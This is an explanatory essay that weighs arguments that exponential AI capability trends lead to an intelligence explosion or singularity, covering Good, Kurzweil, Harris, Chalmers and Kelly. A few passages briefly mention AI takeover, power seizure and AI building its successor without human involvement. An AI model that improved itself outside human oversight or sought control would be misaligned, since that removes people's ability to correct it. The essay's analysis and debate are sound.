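# Does an exponential curve of AI capability lead to a singularity? The argument and the case against extrapolation

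## From a rising curve to a singularity: the claim and its terms

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which machine-driven change outruns human understanding or control. Popular talks and essays usually introduce it with a chart of "intelligence" over time. The line stays near the bottom for most of the chart, then bends upward, crosses a mark labelled "human" and climbs almost vertically. The speaker or writer concludes that an explosion of machine intelligence must follow. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word "singularity" to this discussion in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised it with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

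The chart conflates a trend with a mechanism. The trend is that some measured quantity has grown by a steady percentage for years and looks set to continue. The mechanism is that machines able to design machines will design better ones. Either could hold without the other, so it matters which one the argument for a singularity relies on.

### The shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period of time. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. A logistic curve, or S-curve, looks exponential at first, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. The usual equation for it includes a drag term that grows with the square of the quantity. This term is too small to notice early on but eventually cancels the growth.

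The table starts every curve at 1. It has two super-exponential columns because only some super-exponential curves stay finite forever.

| Year | Linear (add 1 a year) | Exponential (double each year) | Logistic (ceiling of 100) | Super-exponential, always finite (×2, then ×3, then ×4 …) | Super-exponential, infinite at year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.1 |
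| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.9 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 13.9 | 120 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 39.3 | 5,040 | 4 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 | 56.4 | 40,320 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 72.1 | 362,880 | no value |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 39,916,800 | no value |

The last column is a hyperbola, 8 ÷ (8 − t), where t is the year. Its first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within eight years. Yet for most of that time it is the lowest number in its row, and it only catches up with the straight line at year 7. Someone trying to identify the explosive process from the first four years of data would probably choose the hyperbola last.

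The logistic column can mislead in the opposite direction. It almost matches steady doubling through year 2, and at year 4 measurement noise could still hide the difference. By year 10, the steady-doubling value is about eleven times the logistic one.

Analysts often plot such data on a logarithmic axis, where 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line because multiplying by the same factor each year raises the line by the same distance. Super-exponential growth bends upward, while logistic growth starts straight and then flattens out.

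The logarithmic axis also shows that an exponential has no "knee", the point at which it supposedly takes off. On a linear axis topping out at 1,024, a ten-year plot of the doubling column looks nearly flat until about year 7. If the chart ends at year 7, with the axis topping out at 128, the same curve looks nearly flat until about year 4. Any two stretches of an exponential of equal length are scaled copies of each other, so the bend moves whenever someone redraws the axis. The curve's behaviour doesn't change at any point, including the human mark.

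### What people mean by "singularity"

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings of the term, including accelerating change, the arrival of superintelligence, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and a crisis brought on by growing complexity. Some writers use it to mean nearly the opposite of an explosion, the midpoint of an S-curve, where change is fastest and about to slow down. Three of the nine meanings matter most for the chart.

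A mathematical singularity is a date at which the quantity in a model goes to infinity, as the hyperbola does at year 8. Heinz von Foerster and colleagues produced a famous example in 1960 by fitting a hyperbola to the history of world population. Thorstad (2024) recounts in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the population on that curve would have become infinite by 2026. Population did grow explosively, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. The fit had to fail at some point even without falling birth rates. *1960*, a blog essay, points out that even a population with unlimited food cannot grow much faster than doubling every generation, whereas the hyperbola requires doublings in ever shorter times.

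Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that any researcher in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. When a model predicts infinity at a particular date, Ord takes this as a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over before then. This counts against a common objection to the singularity as well as against its enthusiasts. Sandberg complained that critics assume a "singularity" involves an infinity and reject the idea as unphysical, when most of its proponents never needed one.

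The popular sense of "singularity" goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, reported by Stanislaw Ulam in 1958, about accelerating progress and a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as people know them. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, tied the idea to machines of greater than human intelligence and described "a point where our models must be discarded". That is a claim about what people can foresee, without a specific equation. Vinge also called the change "an exponential runaway", which is misleading because steady exponential growth increases a quantity by the same proportion each year.

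An intelligence explosion, which is a narrower idea than either, is a rapidly accelerating improvement of AI caused by AI designing better AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, whether or not people still take part in it. Ord applies the term even where humans do almost all the work. Some writers, including Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), use "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as alternative names for the same chain of events.

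A singularity in one of the three senses need not be a singularity in the others. Suppose that engineers measure a system by its average time between failures. If it stops failing altogether, that measure goes to infinity, which is a mathematical singularity. In Ord's version of the example, the percentage of correct answers has only reached 100, which can happen without an explosion in capability. In his opposite example, AI makes research ten times faster but changes nothing else about the shape of progress. Society would then face a decade of advances every year, which many people would call a singularity in the popular sense, although nothing in the model goes to infinity.

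Even people who welcome the word "singularity" have objected to blending its meanings. In an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought: accelerating change (Kurzweil's), unpredictability (Vinge's) and intelligence explosion (Good's and his own). He wrote that their modest claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. On his view, an intelligence explosion would break today's trend in computer hardware, so anyone who extends that trend to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is denying that such AI would speed up progress.

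### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He had already said in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), that a good enough machine could be set to designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The 1965 version is fuller, but short enough to analyze in its entirety.

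Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, that human intelligence would be left far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

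Good's argument requires each new machine to design a better one, though he leaves this repetition unstated. None of his premises involves a trend, so the argument would be just as strong if AI had made no progress for thirty years and then advanced suddenly. Separately, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, but this does not weaken his reasoning about what such a machine would do.

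The weak point is the word "better", because Good does not say how much better each machine would be than its designer, or how long each round would take. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) reconstructs the argument and identifies the missing assumption as a "proportionality thesis", which holds that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that this thesis might fail if, for example, a 10 per cent gain in one generation yields 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that endless sequence is better than the one before, as Good requires, but the gains compound to a total of only about 21 per cent. Good's premises therefore do not exclude an S-curve with a low ceiling.

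### The popular inference in six steps

Now that the terms have been distinguished, the reasoning behind the chart can be laid out step by step. It is rarely stated this explicitly, and few advocates would accept every step as worded.

1. A measured quantity has grown exponentially.
2. It will go on doing so.
3. It measures general intelligence.
4. It will pass the human level.
5. Machines will then improve themselves.
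6. That improvement will accelerate without practical limit.

The quantity in step 1 has changed. Vinge based it on computer hardware. Recent charts more often use a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need.

Step 4 does follow from steps 2 and 3. An exponential eventually passes any finite level, and if someone has set the human level a thousand times too low, the curve needs only ten more doublings to reach the correct one. This is a real strength of the argument, and it is why disputes over the exact human level rarely sway people who accept the first three steps. It doesn't help if the axis measures something other than general intelligence, because then the human level does not belong on the chart.

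Step 5 comes from Good and does not depend on the curve. The chart is most misleading at step 6, because the line already looks nearly vertical by then. But an exponential is finite at every date. A thousand years of annual doubling multiplies the starting value by a number with 302 digits, and in the following year the value only doubles again. Steady growth may also be too slow to count as an explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2 per cent a year would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that doubling every two years would still take twenty years. Most authors who model an explosion therefore choose a faster form of growth. Thorstad cites a hyperbolic model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

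Step 6 therefore needs a separate premise that once machines do the research, their improvements will raise the percentage rate of growth and keep raising it over a very long climb. The curve cannot establish this, because it mostly records progress made by human researchers, which is weak evidence about the returns to machine effort. Even a rising growth rate would not guarantee that capability becomes infinite. Growth of 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after is super-exponential, but Ord shows that if the pattern continued, capability would remain finite at every date.

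Growth can be "without practical limit" and still be finite. Nearly everyone who uses the phrase would apply it to an S-curve that levels off at a million times the human level, so the fact that all growth ends does not refute the claim. The dispute is over where growth ends and how fast capability rises before then.

Kurzweil and others who argue from the curve defend the whole argument, though Kurzweil himself thought a literal infinity unlikely. Critics reject different steps. Those who hold that intelligence is not a single quantity reject step 3. Step 4 then fails too, because a machine could be far above people in one respect and far below them in another, with no overall level of intelligence. Those who expect growth to meet limits dispute steps 2 and 6. Thorstad is the clearest example. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines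 may approach the human level, but he questions the growth assumptions.

A fourth position holds that only the strength of the feedback matters. Its adherents can accept or reject the first four steps without much change to their view, because a modest curve may precede a runaway, as in the table's last column, and a steep one may precede a plateau, as in the logistic column. For them, the argument depends entirely on the move from step 5 to step 6 and on two quantities that the chart leaves out: how much each generation of AI adds to the next, and how long each generation takes.

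## The case for the curve: Kurzweil, the talks and the argument from iteration

Three arguments lead from progress in machines to an intelligence explosion, and popular talks often conflate them. Extrapolation extends a past trend into the future. A more modest argument holds that any continued progress will be enough, whatever the trend. The argument from iteration sets aside timing and concerns what a machine could design once it surpassed its makers. These arguments have different premises, so evidence against one may leave the others intact.

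### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that most long-range forecasts are too timid because forecasters assume that today's pace of change will continue, which he called the "intuitive linear" view. He estimated that the pace doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. That figure applies each decade's final pace to the whole decade, whereas continuous doubling gives about 15,000. The difference hardly affects his argument. A bigger problem is that nobody has an independent way to measure a "year of progress".

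Kurzweil argues that evolutionary processes accelerate through feedback. Each stage is created with methods that emerged in the previous one, and the process attracts more resources as it becomes more effective. He applies this to both life and technology. The first cells took billions of years, the big changes of the Cambrian period took tens of millions, and by 2001 new technologies were displacing old ones within a few years.

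Kurzweil's law allows for limits on individual technologies. He uses "paradigm" for a particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, and accepts that every paradigm follows an S-curve. He argues that when one approaches its ceiling, another takes over and begins its own climb, so the line along the tops of successive S-curves stays exponential. A stall in one technology is therefore not evidence against his law. For example, he predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end no later than 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would come next.

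Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. The vertical axis shows calculations per second for $1,000, and the machines span five paradigms, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. He estimates that this measure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The points bend upward even on a logarithmic axis, so the growth is super-exponential, though finite at every date. The formula he fitted gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and four months in 2100.

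The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether Kurzweil had chosen points to fit the curves he wanted. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil replied that extra points only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined a machine from 1901 that offered better value than one from 2001. That comparison shows that computers have improved, but it doesn't establish the shape of the curve, because the 2001 machine would also be better value on a straight line or a half-finished S-curve.

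Getting an exponential envelope from S-curves also requires an assumption about how much each new paradigm adds. Suppose a new paradigm arrives every ten years. If each one raises the ceiling tenfold, the envelope is exponential. If each adds the same amount to the ceiling, the envelope is roughly a straight line. If each adds half as much as the one before, the envelope levels off, and the physicist Theodore Modis has argued against Kurzweil that it will. Kurzweil expected exponential growth because computing had already changed paradigm at least four times without losing pace, and candidates for the next change were working in laboratories.

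His essay includes a small mathematical model in which W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the computing power a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = kW, where k is a constant, and the solution is ordinary exponential growth. To reproduce the upward bend, he adds N, the amount people spend on computation, and assumes it also grows exponentially. The equation becomes dW/dt = kNW, so the percentage growth rate, kN, rises with spending.

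In this model, the acceleration comes from rising spending. If spending levelled off, kN would become constant and growth would return to a plain exponential. Even the plain exponential requires a unit of computing to add as much to knowledge late in the process as early on. Kurzweil's rationale is that better computers help engineers design the next ones, but he doesn't measure how much they help or whether the help diminishes.

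Kurzweil accepts that hardware with the brain's computing power is necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. He thinks the most compelling way to get the software is to scan the brain and copy its design. He then stops extrapolating and argues that machines at the human level would far surpass it, because they could copy skills to one another and run much faster than neurons. He also argues that they would then use their intelligence to become more intelligent still.

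*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), hosted by the University of Southern California, reports that Kurzweil expects AI to be able to do everything a person can by 2029, and effective intelligence to increase a billionfold by 2045 as people merge with their machines. It also reports his claim that the exponential trend makes the singularity inevitable. But the trends he plotted in 2001 cover computing, communications, miniaturisation and DNA sequencing, and none measures thinking.

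### Howard's chart and Urban's straight lines

The data scientist Jeremy Howard (2014) presented a similar curve in his TEDxBrussels talk, *The wonderful and terrifying implications of computers that can learn*. He spent most of the talk on results from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on data. In 2011 one system recognised German traffic signs about twice as well as people did. By 2014 the error rate in image recognition had fallen to 6 per cent, which he described as better than human.

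In the last two minutes, he told the audience that human performance grows gradually, while deep learning "grows in capability exponentially". He said people conclude that computers are still "pretty dumb", but that in five years computers would be "off this chart".

Howard gave no doubling time and no unit for capability, and without a unit nobody can check whether the five-year forecast came true. Thorstad holds that any singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity before claiming that it will accelerate. Error rates are a poor candidate because they cannot fall below zero.

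Howard had another reason, which doesn't depend on the chart. Engines brought a step change in capability during the Industrial Revolution, but capability levelled off once engines were supplying power wherever people could use them. He argued that machine learning "never settles down" because computers that are better at intellectual work can build better computers, which is Good's argument again. The contrast with engines is less clear than he made it sound. Steam came to drive the machine tools that cut parts for better engines, so there was a feedback loop there too, and by his own account the growth still levelled off.

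In *The AI Revolution*, the blogger Tim Urban (2015) thought people find such forecasts hard to believe because they reason in straight lines. Someone predicting the next thirty years will naturally look at how much changed in the last thirty, and someone a little cleverer will use the current rate of change. Urban thought both would guess too low because the rate itself is rising. Dashorst (2015) quotes the passage in a post also titled *The AI Revolution*.

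He also invented a half-joking measure, the Die Progress Unit, which is the number of years a person would have to travel into the future for the shock of progress to kill them. In his text, which ChatGPT Lab reposts, one unit took over 100,000 years in hunter-gatherer times, about 12,000 after the Agricultural Revolution, and only a few hundred for someone leaving 1750.

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication that covered a later talk, reports that Urban described this as a change from linear to exponential progress. His numbers do not fit an exponential. Under steady exponential growth, every unit should last equally long if a unit multiplies technology by a fixed factor. If a unit instead adds a fixed amount, the third should last more than half as long as the second. Taken literally, the sequence is super-exponential, but it consists of three guesses about how much change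 would be fatal.

The claim that people overlook exponential growth has some support. Kurzweil's example is the Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s without the public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years, and the effect was obvious. In a talk that the Long Now Foundation (2005) summarised, he complained that people look at short sections of an exponential and imagine straight lines.

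Researchers disagree about how people think about exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2021) report in *Intuition and Exponential Growth* that some believe humans think linearly, some that they "linearize" the curve, and others that both descriptions are too restrictive. But even if everyone thought linearly, this would only explain why people underestimate exponential growth where it occurs. Someone without this bias would still need data to tell an exponential from the lower half of an S-curve.

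### Harris and the claim that any progress is enough

In a 2016 TED talk, the author Sam Harris gave up the exponential altogether. "We don't need exponential progress," he told the audience. "We just need to keep going." He challenged anyone who doubted that superintelligent AI was possible to find fault with one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
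2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Human beings do not stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near one.

Harris argued that if all three hold, people will eventually build machines smarter than themselves, and those machines will begin to improve themselves. In his view, any rate of progress is enough for this to happen.

This is a safer starting point than Kurzweil's. Many people who expect Moore's law to fail would still expect computers to be better in fifty years. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose machines start at zero on some scale of ability and gain 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. They improve every year forever but never reach 1, so if the human level is 2, they never get halfway there.

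Harris therefore needs a further premise about the size of the improvements. A yearly gain that never fell below some fixed positive amount, however small, would be enough. The gains could even shrink towards zero if they did so slowly enough, since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. But that sum first passes 10 at the 12,367th term. At one term a year, progress that is certain to reach its goal could take longer than recorded history, so the rate matters to anyone deciding whether to worry now.

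Harris obscured this gap by offering the audience two doors: either progress in building intelligent machines stops permanently, which he thought only the destruction of civilisation could cause, or it continues year after year. But the second option includes progress in which the gains halve each year, and that would not lead to a singularity.

The human brain supplies part of the missing premise. As Harris pointed out, ordinary matter already produces general intelligence in people's heads, so physics does not impose a ceiling below the human level. Progress could still converge too low for other reasons. A line of research can run out of ideas or data long before it reaches a physical limit, and knowing that general intelligence is possible doesn't tell engineers that their approach will produce it.

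The human brain also doesn't prove that intelligence can exceed the human level, so Harris needs his third assumption. He supported it with a "spectrum of intelligence" that runs from a chicken through ordinary people to John von Neumann and beyond. Critics who deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale reject this picture. Harris also argued that even a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of their work in a week, because electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones.

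The multiplication is right, but it is based on the speed of components. How fast a machine thinks also depends on how many steps it needs for each thought. A program that took a million times as many steps in sequence as the brain would have no speed advantage. A faster team would also still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

### Chalmers's argument from iteration

Chalmers doesn't rely on a trend or on steady yearly progress. In 2010 he thought hardware curves were a poor guide because the main obstacle was finding the right software. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

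Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" exceeds that human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

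Every step is conditional on no "defeater" intervening, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. Harris, by contrast, told his audience that there was no way to stop the development of AI.

Chalmers goes further than Harris by describing two possible routes to AI. People may learn to simulate a brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, or they may repeat what evolution did, but faster, since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight.

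Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom identified a weakness in the evolutionary route. Even if intelligence evolved on very few planets, anyone asking about it would live on one of them, so its appearance on Earth is weak evidence that it evolves easily. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers accepted that, given such worries, his case rests mainly on the simulation argument.

Whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people produce the AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, and improving a brain simulation only makes it more faithful to the brain. Machine learning looks more promising, because researchers can improve the algorithm and extend the training.

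Chalmers argues for the climb to AI++ with a sequence of machines, each more intelligent than its designer by at least a minimum improvement, δ. The sequence depends on the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in design ability. Suppose that δ is 10 per cent and that people, at level 1, can design a machine at level 1.1. That machine can then design one at 1.21, which can design one at 1.331, and so on. After 49 generations, intelligence has increased more than a hundredfold.

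The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases reaches a limit. That is a good objection to Harris, but Chalmers had already stipulated that the increases never fall below δ. The dispute is therefore about the thesis itself. Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had focused on it.

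Chalmers's own argument for the thesis is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Alan Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Chalmers adds that the thesis need not hold forever, only for enough generations to reach AI++.

The Turing example is weak support for the thesis because it compares two people facing the same problem, whereas the thesis concerns a succession of designers, each starting with the problems the previous one could not solve. Thorstad concludes that Chalmers's defence fails to overcome the case for scepticism.

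A teacher at a discussion in Berkeley suggested a parallel to Good's argument. Training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, so a superteacher who surpasses every existing teacher could train even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains may bring diminishing returns. Designing AI may be different, but Good's reasoning has the same form in both cases, so a defender of the intelligence explosion needs evidence about AI design in particular.

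Chalmers's argument requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. If the other abilities didn't rise too, programming ability could explode while skill at science or at making peace stayed much the same. The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity.

Chalmers also distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers are themselves computers. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, as on the hyperbola in the earlier table, and the whole series fits into four years. Progress keeps accelerating, at least until it reaches the physical limits that Chalmers acknowledges, unlike in the test of Harris's argument, where it stalled because the gains shrank.

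### The case in 2025 and 2026

Recent advocates usually combine extrapolation with iteration. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the AI developer Anthropic extended the trend in the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and wrote that if the trend holds, these systems could complete tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its successor without human involvement at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, concentrates on the consequences, including AI takeover, new weapons and the seizure of power by whoever controls superintelligence.

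The best current evidence for the curve is how quickly AI scores on difficult tests have risen. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a collection of mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best AI system scored about 5 per cent. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43. The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

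The two scores come from different sets of problems. Epoch's correction addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and these errors may have lowered the early scores. But even if the same share of Tier 4 problems had errors, that could not explain a score as low as 5 per cent.

This result bears on the premise missing from Harris's argument, because progress in mathematics did not level off below the difficulty of problems that almost every attempt had failed to solve fourteen months earlier. It is weaker evidence for exponential growth. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so they must level off on any test that AI systems eventually master, whatever happens to the underlying ability. The result also does not test the proportionality thesis, because a mathematics score doesn't measure how much one generation of AI contributed to the design of the next.

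## The case that intelligence is not one quantity

A chart of rising intelligence needs a vertical axis on which every mind has a place, with people above squirrels and future machines above people. High scores in mathematics don't provide that axis, because a system may solve research problems and still fail at things most people find easy. Some critics go further and deny that minds have an overall level of intelligence. If they are right, step 3 of the popular inference fails, because there is no general intelligence to plot.

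### Kelly's five heresies

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the best-known version of this case in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He thought that the expectation of a superhuman AI rested on assumptions without evidence, and he set out five "heresies" that he considered better supported:

1. Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.
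2. People do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs.
3. Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

Kelly's case rests mostly on his first heresy, that intelligence is not one quantity. He compared the usual picture of intelligence to loudness, where a small animal is quiet, a genius is loud, and something louder still is easy to imagine. If that picture were right, he argued, people could rank an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence, but nobody has a measurement that would do it. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could, but it is dim in other ways. The New Atlantis, endorsing the essay, added that dogs read human tone of voice and posture in ways that chimpanzees cannot, while crows use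 tools in ways that dogs cannot.

Kelly expected machines to follow the same pattern and predicted "a Cambrian explosion rather than a nuclear explosion". Aircraft fly with propellers and fixed wings instead of flapping, and he thought engineers would likewise invent many new ways of thinking, each strong in some respects and weak in others.

His second heresy comes from engineering, where a tool that does everything rarely does any one thing best. An essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, also from 2017, tried to support it with the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that an algorithm's gains on one class of problems are offset by losses on another. That result depends on counting all possible problems equally. Suppose a program has to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. Over all possible strings of a given length, every prediction rule is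 right exactly half the time. But strings that record real events, such as day and night, have patterns, and a rule that detects patterns will do better on them than one that does not.

The essay's author accepted this limit and relied on a looser principle from evolution, that no organism is the fittest in every environment. A reader replied that people are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. The reader argued that there may be a boundary at which any further gain in one ability requires a loss in another, but that people could be a long way from it.

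This heresy has held up less well than the first. In a later note, the same author conceded that single AI systems had become good at many tasks. He expected human-equivalent general AI within his lifetime, but still thought true superintelligence was impossible.

The third heresy concerns the computer science principle that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation if it has unlimited memory and time. Kelly pointed out that real computers have neither, and inferred that thinking very much like a person's may require something very much like brain tissue. Even if that is true, it only limits how closely a machine can imitate human thought, and a machine could outperform people without thinking as they do. The last two heresies are about whether growth in intelligence runs out and whether thinking alone produces discoveries. Those questions would matter just as much if intelligence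 were a single quantity.

Kelly ended by admitting that he could be wrong. He wrote that someone might discover a universal measure of intelligence, and that the chance of some kind of AI singularity was greater than zero.

### Total and partial orders

The philosopher Vincent Müller put the first heresy into mathematical terms in the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that the set of intelligent agents is "totally-ordered", and complained that neither discusses intelligence at any length. The sentence is missing from the singularity section of the 2026 revision, but the distinction behind it remains the clearest way to state the objection.

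In a total order, such as people ranked by height, for any two members, either they tie or one ranks above the other. In a partial order, some pairs have no ranking. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for three agents.

| Agent | Writing code | Designing experiments | Judging people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| System X | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| System Y | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose that one agent counts as more intelligent than another only if it scores higher on every skill. System Y is then more intelligent than the person. System X and the person can't be ranked, because X is better at code and experiments but much worse at judging people. They aren't tied either, because any small improvement to X would then put it ahead, but raising its coding score from 9 to 10 still leaves the two unranked.

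Averaging the scores would produce a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. If all three skills count equally, the person averages 6.7 and X averages 6.3. If coding counts twice as much as each of the other skills, X leads 7 to 6.25. System Y ranks first under any weights.

The more skills we compare, the less often one agent is better than another at all of them. If scores on different skills were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen agents would beat the other on every skill a quarter of the time with three skills, but only once in 512 times with ten.

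The New Atlantis conceded, though, that people who are good at some mental tasks tend to be good at others, which is why a single score can usefully summarize a person. The same may not be true of machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that their capabilities are diversifying instead of converging on one factor.

Even a ranking of all AI systems by intelligence would not be enough to show that progress is exponential. Geologists rank minerals by hardness from talc at 1 to diamond at 10, according to which mineral scratches which. The numbers give only the order, so it makes no sense to say that a mineral at 8 is twice as hard as one at 4. Ord argues that even if everyone agreed on a ranking of AI systems, it would be unclear which numbers to assign them. Progress could be exponential on one fairly natural scale and linear on another.

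Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that each additional level in a machine's hierarchy of processing takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so exponentially growing effort adds levels at a linear pace. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion. But the reply doesn't settle whether intelligence is growing linearly or exponentially unless there is a reason to measure it by the number of levels rather than by what a machine can do at each level.

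### Being better at everything

In the table, System Y comes out ahead of the person however the dimensions are weighted. This is the main reply to Kelly. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, made it soon after his essay appeared. The post accepted that intelligence may have many dimensions, but denied that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. Its example was playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than the post's author at all of them, and is therefore the better centre fielder under any weighting of the skills.

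The reply refutes Kelly's first heresy as he worded it, because a comparison can have a clear answer without a single dimension. The reply also fits Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". That definition needs no overall scale, although Bostrom also writes about machines reaching a "human baseline" of general ability, which seems to need one.

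A reader of the Princeton post pointed out that everyone knows which skills make a good centre fielder, but nobody has an equivalent list for intelligence. If the list includes every mental skill, hardly any mind will beat another on all of them. People would not beat squirrels, because squirrels are better at finding acorns. If the list includes only the relevant skills, someone has to decide which ones are relevant, and leaving a skill out amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

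This difficulty is real but smaller than Kelly's. If two people agree that coding and judgement of character both belong on the list, they will agree about System Y even if they disagree about how much each ability matters. For a claim about jobs or scientific research, the purpose also narrows the list, so acorns can be left off.

The reply cannot support the single crossing point on the popular chart. The Princeton post predicts that if machine intelligence stays multi-dimensional, machines will overtake people gradually, in more and more respects. Step 4 then becomes a series of separate crossings. Each needs its own evidence, because a steep rise in coding ability is little help in predicting when a machine will judge people well.

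### A scale made from every possible problem

Another response is to look for weights that are not arbitrary. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) calls the view behind this search "intelligence realism". Realists hold that a single universal process constitutes intelligence in all systems, that science can discover it, and that researchers can rank systems by how closely they approximate it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly places future systems along a "continuum of machine intelligence" that ends in a theoretical ideal called Universal AI.

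The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known formal scale of this kind. It adds up an agent's performance across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. An environment's weight is 2<sup>−K</sup>, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

Every agent gets one number, so any two agents can be compared. But switching programming languages can change the length of the shortest program by up to a fixed number of bits. If that limit is 100 bits, a weight can change by a factor of up to 2<sup>100</sup>. No general method can find the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the exact score. The scale also may not track what people mean by intelligence. The Intrinsic Perspective claims that even Einstein would do badly on it, since most possible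 problems resemble spotting two matching pixels on a television screen.

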